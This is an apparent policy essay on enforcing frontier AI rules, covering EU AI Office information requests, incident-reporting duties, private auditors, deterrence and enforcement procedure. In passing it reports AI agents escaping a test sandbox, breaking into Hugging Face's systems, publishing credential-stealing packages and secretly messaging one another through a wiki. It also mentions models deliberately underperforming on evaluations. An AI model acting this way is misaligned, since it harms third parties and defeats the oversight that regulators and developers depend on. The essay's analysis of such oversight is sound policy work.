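The AI Office could do little with the information at first, because it could not compel answers until 2 August. Its evaluation unit had 36 people at that point (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. By 26 August the Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer.

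In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. The questions covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed, according to a Commission spokesperson whose account Uuk relays.

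On 6 December, nearly five months after the breach, the Commission was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is slow even for a regulator whose powers are new. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

### Which duty should have caught it?

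Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty was already in force at the time of the breach. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face, so in that sense the duty worked.

But OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the breach, as Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI products such as medical software, before they added the chapter on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious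 harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly fit the breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Neither is binding, so if a company that hadn't signed the code refused to report a breach, a court would have to decide whether the Commission can read the definition of a serious incident so broadly.

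In the United States, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena think the breach could have fallen only into the category for deceptive models, and they doubt that it met every condition. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to incidents that qualify.

A report in the spring would have been the most valuable. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from the sandbox. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Neither event had yet harmed Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether Article 55 covers near misses. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it should cover those that indicate a materially higher risk. Wei and Heim go further in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), defining an incident as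 any event that "did or could have caused harm".

OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that it read the duty narrowly. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report.

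Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents spent two months using an abandoned German wiki to pass messages to one another and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a report but declined to say when OpenAI sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident.

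Outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems cases, and Hugging Face detected its own intruders. A reporting system that depends on the developer noticing first would have missed much of this. Victims, researchers and employees should be able to file reports too. The Commission already has a whistleblower tool and could easily add a form for companies that find an unfamiliar AI agent on their servers.

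### Models that never reach the market

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. This matters because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market (Article 2(8), cited in Küsters, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) observes that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems.

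Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident fell within the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. A report that left out the internal model would then hardly have contained the "relevant information" the Act requires. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. The Commission may argue that OpenAI failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

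Hadfield's register has a similar gap for models that only their developers use. A developer registers when it wants to deploy a model, and customers enforce the rule by checking for registration, but an internal model has no customers. These models are likely to be the most capable in existence, and during some tests they run with fewer safeguards than a public product.

California's regulators can see a little more, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. But each developer decides which assessments to carry out, so a developer that assesses its models less carefully has less to report. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose combining regular reports on unreleased models with minimum requirements for the assessments. The entity-based approach also suits reporting rules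 well. LawAI recommends that California apply the duty to report incidents to the developer as a whole, so that it covers all of the company's general-purpose models, including those still in training and those below the compute threshold.

Developers could object that they train so many experimental models that they would spend their time filling in forms. The law could avoid most of this paperwork by requiring advance disclosure only when a company gives a highly capable model tools, such as the ability to run code or use company accounts. Disclosure is much less urgent for an experimental model that isn't connected to anything.

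### Who should see the information?

Hadfield would keep registry filings inside the government. Companies would disclose more if rivals couldn't read their training methods, and a detailed published account of how an agent escaped could help attackers. Other laws could require public transparency.

The argument for making a register public is that a secret one lets officials monitor developers but prevents anyone else from checking the officials' work. The State Comptroller's staff noticed problems that New York City's agency had missed, and any outsider could have made the same check because employers had published the material. Outsiders also contribute expertise. Arnold and Llerena say that many of the questions investigators ought to ask came from public discussion of the Hugging Face breach, much of it among academics and employees of rival companies. Hugging Face's chief executive,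 Clem Delangue, wants a legal duty to publish records of what engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

Most of the conflict disappears if different readers get different information at different times. The regulator needs the full record immediately. Other developers need a quick warning about the flaw because their own agents might exploit it, but California's law doesn't let officials send them one. The public can wait until the companies have repaired the flaw, but should then get a proper account of the incident, not just California's annual summary, which combines all incidents.

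Bastians and Herbosch also suggest protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could have protected OpenAI if it had reported the sandbox escape in May, though it wouldn't have excused the break-in at Hugging Face two months later.

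## Can private auditors do part of the regulator's work?

Checking what developers report takes skilled people and better tests than governments now have, and Hadfield doubts that governments would be good at inventing those tests. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and Hadfield, proposed that licensed private firms compete to do this work. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Hadfield and Clark call the scheme a regulatory market and develop it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they later revised.

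### How a regulatory market would work

For the bioweapon rule, the scheme would have four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, no model may raise the risk that a terrorist group builds a biological weapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools.
2. The government licenses several private regulators. A group of experts reviews each applicant's methods and approves those that justify high confidence in a model that passes.
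3. By a set date, every frontier developer must hire one of them. The private regulator decides which tests to run and which safeguards to require. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government.
4. The government keeps checking the private regulators' results and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short.

Developers can switch between private regulators, which compete on cost and convenience. The regulators aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because each must achieve the same outcome to hold a licence. One that invented a cheaper and equally reliable test would win clients, and Hadfield and Clark expect this prospect to attract investors and engineers who would never join a government agency. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. A developer might then satisfy Canada and Japan with one set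 of tests, even if the two governments never agreed on a common standard.

An ordinary auditor has a narrower job than a private regulator. An accountant auditing a company compares its books with rules that somebody else wrote and gives an opinion. A private regulator would write the detailed rules itself, and the government could authorise it to collect fines.

American securities regulation already has a private body that writes and enforces rules, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its members are broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. One of its rules requires each firm to have a system for supervising its staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and oversees how it operates.

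Hadfield points out that FINRA differs from a regulatory market in two ways. FINRA has no competitors, although the 1938 law behind the arrangement allowed for more than one such body, and the SEC reviews its rules and procedures instead of requiring it to achieve set outcomes. Some scholars complain that FINRA now behaves like a government agency and has lost the benefits of being private. But its monopoly also has an advantage, since a broker that finds FINRA strict can't switch to a more lenient competitor.

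The independent verification organisations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would test models, much as Hadfield's private regulators would. But the revised FRONTIER bill has no binding safety standards, so the government would have no required level of safety to hold these organisations to. MONITOR comes closer to Hadfield's scheme because its licensing system requires somebody to decide what is safe enough.

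### The audits Illinois will require

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Most states do not require developers to hire them. Illinois is the exception, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but its annual audits do not start until 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety.

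The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. It describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer must give the auditor all the documents reasonably needed, without redactions. But it may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises, which could make it hard to compare thousands of pages of test records.

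The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and material that could threaten security if it describes what it removed and why. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026), so the state will rely on a version that the audited company has edited.

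A larger problem is that the auditor checks each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself. According to ARI, all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that lets novices complete 10% more steps of a harmless stand-in for weapons work, then raises the threshold to 20% shortly before a launch. Illinois law requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the auditor could still truthfully report that the developer had complied with its framework.

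### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much it matters that a company picks its own auditor. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

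Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
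- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

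The researchers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants still under the old system and found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors.

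The plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a modest fall compared with the normal variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts because they had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Without those powers, honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less.

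Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and re-measurement alone would deter little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

The Illinois audits have one important feature in common with the new system and lack most of the others:

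| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | In practice, yes | No | No |
| Independent re-checks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | None in the audit provisions |
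| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |

Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings is useful, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. The state also didn't adopt the three-year limit that had failed to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. New York City's hiring law also lets employers choose and pay their auditors, and companies in other industries normally do the same. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making American companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

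Illinois could fix much of this with a short amendment. The attorney general could draw each developer's auditor at random from an approved list, and a levy on developers could pay the fees. Re-checking would be harder than in Gujarat, because two honest red teams might find different weaknesses in the same model, while two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. Random assignment also needs competent auditors with no ties to the developer, and there may be very few of them in 2028.

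### When does careful regulation pay?

Private regulators could have poor incentives even if the government paid them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with evolutionary game theory, which models players who copy whoever around them is doing well. The players are AI companies and private regulators, and a government sets the regulators' payments.

In the paper's main example, two companies race to finish a valuable AI system. A company that skips safety work is 50% faster but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Under the paper's formulas, each company gets about 49 points if both are careful. If only one skips safety work, it averages 60 points after allowing for disasters, and its rival gets almost nothing. If both skip it, they get 30 each. Each company therefore does better by skipping safety work whatever the other does, although both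 would get more if both were careful than if neither were.

A careful regulator can change this. It catches a reckless company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival then gets about 44 points, less than the 49 it would get by being careful. But careful regulation takes one more point off the regulator's payoff than lax regulation, which catches nobody. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave.

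The paper compares two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under a bounty scheme, a regulator receives 1.2 points when it catches a reckless company. Under what the paper calls vigilant incentives, the regulator receives the 1.2 points whether or not it catches one, but the government takes them back if it discovers that the regulator missed a reckless company. The table shows what a regulator earns on average, after costs.

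| How the companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies will probably adapt to the regulator they have. A careful regulator deters recklessness, so under the bounty scheme it has nobody to catch and earns nothing to cover its costs. Under vigilant incentives, it keeps the payment because it hasn't missed anything, while a lax regulator loses it. Since a lax regulator in this example catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

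In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, bounties had almost no effect on safety. Vigilant incentives often produced careful regulators and safe companies, but some recklessness remained. This may be because a lax regulator earns more than a careful one once companies are reliably safe (top row), so regulators become complacent and companies can go back to cutting corners.

Bova and colleagues conclude that a regulatory market balances safety against speed better than direct government regulation, but their model gives little reason to prefer private regulators to a competent agency for catastrophic risks, such as those covered by the bioweapon rule. They assumed that a government regulator would detect recklessness as often as a careful private one, and found that the government would then deter more of it. The market did better overall because the government also slowed companies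 down when society would gain from taking the risk. They also found that this overregulation matters little once accidents do enough harm to outsiders, as a biological attack would. The argument for using private regulators against such risks has to be that governments can't build a competent agency quickly enough, or that competition would produce much better tests.

### Are private regulators easier to capture?

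Bova and colleagues didn't model regulatory capture, the most common worry about private regulators. The companies that private regulators oversee are also their customers, so the regulators have a reason to be lenient.

Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no more likely than public ones to be captured by the companies they oversee, and may well be less likely. Public regulators can be captured because politicians need campaign donations, officials may hope for jobs in the industry, and agencies depend on companies for information. A private regulator also wants to please its clients, but it loses all of them if the government revokes its licence. It can use its fees to pay for expertise, which makes it harder for companies to mislead, and its competitors have a reason to tell the government if it cheats.

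Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a discouraging precedent for private auditors. Banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid an agency to grade each one. The grades had legal force, because regulations limited many investors to highly rated bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

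Duflo and colleagues mention a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if it was favouring its customers.

Hadfield and Clark cite the rating agencies as a warning about weak oversight. The law protected the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and the government had no formal system for supervising them. A regulatory market would have such a system. But the agencies also show that competition alone doesn't improve private oversight, because it pushes ratings up if customers want high ones.

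Boeing's 737 MAX shows a different failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the aircraft's design on its behalf. Software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded and inadequate FAA oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly criticised before the crashes.

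This case is stronger evidence against self-certification than against regulatory markets, because the people approving the design worked for the company that wanted it approved. Hadfield's private regulators would at least be separate companies. But the public agency also failed to supervise the people it had delegated the checks to, and Hadfield's scheme would give a public agency that same job.

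Hadfield's claim about capture therefore seems too optimistic for frontier AI. The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence works only if the government is willing to carry it out, and politicians who might go easy on an AI company could also go easy on its regulator. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If eight developers shared four private regulators equally, each regulator would have two clients and would lose about half its income if one left. Revoking a regulator's licence would leave two developers without a regulator, perhaps just before a launch, and both would lobby against the revocation.

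Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market needs enough developers to support several regulators, and suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easy to switch regulators. Easy switching puts pressure on strict regulators as well as slow or expensive ones. The Gujarat experiment instead prevented plants from choosing their auditors. For frontier AI, it would be safer for the government to assign developers to licensed regulators for fixed terms. Regulators could still compete for licenses and for assignments, with more assignments going to the more accurate ones.

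ARI would allow private assurance only under stricter conditions than Hadfield's. The government would have the final say on safety standards, and an agency would have to enforce them. Government evaluators would do the assessments at first, and private assessors would take over only if a healthy market developed. The government would always keep the power to act when private checks failed. ARI also opposes treating compliance as a defence against lawsuits under state law, so a court could still examine a developer's conduct even if a lenient assessor had passed its model.

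ARI's order still looks better for catastrophic risks, although it requires the government to hire testers now, which Hadfield's scheme is partly meant to avoid. A legal duty to buy assurance would help create private suppliers. Hadfield and Clark expect non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, to attract donations or investors once the law guarantees demand.

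### Can a government measure results it can't produce?

Both the vigilant incentives and the threat to revoke a licence work only if the government can tell when a private regulator has failed. Hadfield argues that this is easier than regulating AI directly, because officials can judge a result without knowing how to achieve it. For some results, they plainly can. A transport department can count crashes per million miles without being able to build a self-driving car, and it could revoke a private regulator's licence if the cars that regulator supervised crashed too often. A city can calculate impact ratios for hiring software.

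Bioweapon attacks are too rare for their number to show whether a private regulator is working, so the first clear evidence that it had failed could be a disaster. In Hadfield and Clark's own example, an expert group would instead decide whether a firm's red-teaming "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe, and would also judge what counts as state-of-the-art. This means evaluating the firm's methods, so the government would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

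Hadfield also argues that private regulators should be easier to supervise than AI companies partly because there would be fewer of them, but this argument too is weaker at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so private regulators wouldn't much reduce the number of organisations the government has to watch there.

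An AI agency could measure a private regulator's performance without waiting for an attack. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The agency could do the same with planted flaws. For example, it could train a model to give expert help with a harmless laboratory procedure only when the user includes an unusual phrase, then send the model to a private regulator under a fictitious developer's name.

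The government could tell good private regulators from bad ones by planting even a few flaws for them to find. If it planted five, a firm that finds 60% of such flaws would find all five only 8% of the time, while a firm that finds 95% would do so 77% of the time. The government could use the results to estimate the detection rate, which Bova and colleagues consider a crucial measure of a regulatory market's health. The results would also give it a fair basis for revoking a licence or assigning more work.

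The method tests only for dangers that officials have thought of, and a private regulator might learn to recognise a planted model and search it more thoroughly than a client's. The agency would therefore also need to repeat some of the private regulator's tests on clients' models, as the engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat.

Both kinds of check need technical staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for competing private governance bodies that draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, predicts that AI agents will let small teams do much more of this work. They would also help a small government team. A team that designs planted flaws and repeats a sample of tests could be smaller than one that tests every frontier model, but the government would need it in place before issuing the first licence.

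## What makes enforcement credible?

Whether developers obey a rule depends on what they expect to happen if a regulator learns they broke it. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a firm that weighs only money complies when the expected penalty, which is its probability multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

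### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $68 billion. The bioweapon rule requires one more month of testing before it releases a new model, and skipping that month would gain it $500 million. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this developer could be fined at most $2.04 billion. If the chance of paying that maximum is above about 25% (500/2,040), the developer does better to finish the testing.

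A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in Illinois and New York, would not deter a developer that gains $500 million by breaking the law. Even if it were certain to pay the fine, it would still come out $499 million ahead. A state would have to count more than 500 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain.

| Penalty | Cost to the developer in today's money | Probability needed to deter |
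|---|---|---|
| 3% of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 25% |
| The same fine, paid five years later (10% annual discount) | $1.27 billion | 39% |
| 3% of $10 billion | $300 million | No probability is enough |
| $1 million | $1 million | No probability is enough |

The second row shows the effect of delay, since a company can invest the money until it has to pay. The third row matters because the AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. In competition cases, EU authorities normally use the year before the decision. If they do the same here, a fast-growing company could face a much higher maximum from a slow decision than from a quick one.

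A 25% chance of paying is also hard to achieve. Someone has to detect the breach, the regulator has to act on it, and the fine has to survive any court challenge. If the chances of these are 50%, 60% and 80%, the overall chance is 24%, just below the 25% needed. The 3% figure is also only a maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the Act's text on these fines, says that a fine must be proportionate and that the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

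The calculation leaves out several things that make companies more careful. A public finding of wrongdoing can cost a developer customers and staff, or help victims sue it. Many managers also want to obey the law, or don't want to help anyone build a biological weapon. But the calculation also leaves out reasons why fines may deter less. A start-up close to bankruptcy may not care about a fine it could never pay, and an executive may expect to leave before the fine arrives. Fines also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe doesn't think it is breaking the rule.

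### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should base their response on how a firm behaves. Some firms want to comply and need advice, while others comply only under threat, and a regulator often can't tell which kind it is dealing with. It should therefore start with persuasion, escalate if the firm doesn't cooperate, and ease off when it does.

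Ayres and Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where officials advise and persuade. Above that come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. Starting at the base saves money and avoids antagonising firms that would have cooperated anyway. But persuasion works on reluctant firms because they know harsher steps can follow. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a company makes a weak threat, because firms know it will rarely be willing to do so.

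This approach suits frontier AI in one respect, because the same few developers will deal with the same regulator for years and so have a reason to protect their reputations for cooperation. It suits the bioweapon rule less well, because a regulator that tries persuasion first may lose the months in which it could have prevented an attack. Braithwaite later described starting with persuasion as a presumption that officials can override, and a model failing a bioweapon test would be a good reason to override it.

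Few studies have tested the whole theory. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) used survey data from Australian businesses that the national competition regulator had investigated. They found little sign that the regulator escalated and eased off as the theory recommends. Where it did, compliance improved as predicted, but the effects were small.

Research on the separate parts of the theory is more informative. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai (1991) asked the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes how likely they thought they were to be caught and punished for breaking the rules, and how much punishment would hurt. Expected punishment did little to explain which homes followed the rules, although the perceived chance of detection had some effect. This is evidence against relying on the simple formula, at least for organisations whose managers have motives other than profit.

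Fines seem to matter more in heavy industry. In a study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

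More inspections don't necessarily improve compliance much. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and its inspectors could already identify many of them.

For AI, I would give the most weight to the evidence from paper mills, because frontier developers are also profit-seeking firms that watch how their regulator treats competitors. If they respond as the mills did, the first serious fine on one developer would influence all of them.

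### What can the AI Office do?

The EU's AI Office has most of an enforcement pyramid. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use five kinds of power over providers of general-purpose AI models.

The AI Office's mildest enforcement power is to request documents or information. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has since sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins.

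Next, the Commission can evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the documents aren't enough or to investigate a serious risk. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. By late November the office was still working out how to do the most thorough kind of evaluation, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 to discuss questions about this kind of evaluation, including who would be qualified to do it and what access evaluators should have.

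If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. For the bioweapon rule, a company might promise to add a filter and have outsiders test it before the next release.

The Commission can go further and restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a spokesman mentioned this power in September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. The spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

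The last power is to fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover. It supports all the others, because a provider can be fined for ignoring an information request or a corrective measure, or for refusing access to a model.

A withdrawal could cost a developer more than a fine, although the fine usually comes last in such lists. If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose more than the maximum fine after two months off the market. But a withdrawal would hurt European businesses that had built products on the model. The Commission would find it hard to justify a withdrawal over missing paperwork, so the threat is probably credible only when the danger is serious.

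Until August 2027, the EU's full enforcement powers don't cover models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The office has a small staff for this work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. That is barely more than one for each company that received an information request in August, and evaluating a single frontier model could occupy several people for months. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels cost much less than inspections and may do more to raise the chance of detecting violations.

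By 6 December, four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over the break-ins. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend starting with questions, so the slow start doesn't show that the office is weak. But the office has already judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. If their later answers are also inadequate and nothing follows, other developers will learn that the office is unlikely to use the upper levels of the pyramid. The unclear law is one legitimate reason for caution. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Losing the first case in court would make later threats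 less believable.

### How would a case proceed?

The Commission published draft rules on evaluations and fines in March 2026 and adopted them on 20 July. The final text is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A case that ends in a fine would go through these steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can investigate before this, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market.
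2. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
3. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they can't show it to the company.
4. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes.
5. The Commission decides, and the company can go to court.

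The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company can't escape a fine by stalling. But the rules set no deadline for the Commission to finish a case.

Industry and safety groups disagreed most about access to models. The draft let the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every kind of access the company's own employees have. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that weights are a valuable target for spies and criminals and that evaluators don't need them. It suggested testing through a controlled connection or in a secure environment that the developer runs.

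The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, takes the opposite view. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), argues that evaluators can miss serious risks if they see only a model's answers. It cites the testing group METR, which warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 could not reliably detect a model that was deliberately underperforming. The institute also wanted access to versions of a model without its safeguards, which show what the model can do if somebody bypasses the safeguards.

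Both sides have a point, and their positions are partly compatible, because evaluators could work with the weights on the developer's own computers without taking a copy. The final rules kept the list of possible types of access but added that access must suit the aims of the evaluation.

The draft would also have let the Commission make developers switch off the logs that record what evaluators do. A developer that can watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. CCIA Europe (2026), another trade association, replied that logs are essential for security and that the AI Act requires developers to protect their models. The final rules let the Commission have logging disabled only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It might be better for a third party to keep the logs sealed until the evaluation ends, which would prevent cheating and still leave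 a record if someone stole the weights.

The two trade associations won some procedural changes. The minimum time to reply rose from 14 days to 21, although CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. Companies can now raise concerns about the experts who will test their models. BSA also wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both standard in EU competition cases, but got neither in the final rules. A hearing would be worth the extra weeks in a case that depends on how a model works, because engineers from both sides could question each other's evidence.

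The most serious legal objection is to the Commission's power to take interim measures. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act doesn't give the Commission this power over models, and that a regulation implementing the Act can't add it. The Commission kept the power anyway. If a court sided with CCIA Europe, the Commission could still use the Act itself to ask a company to restrict a model, but it might lose time when it needed to act quickly.

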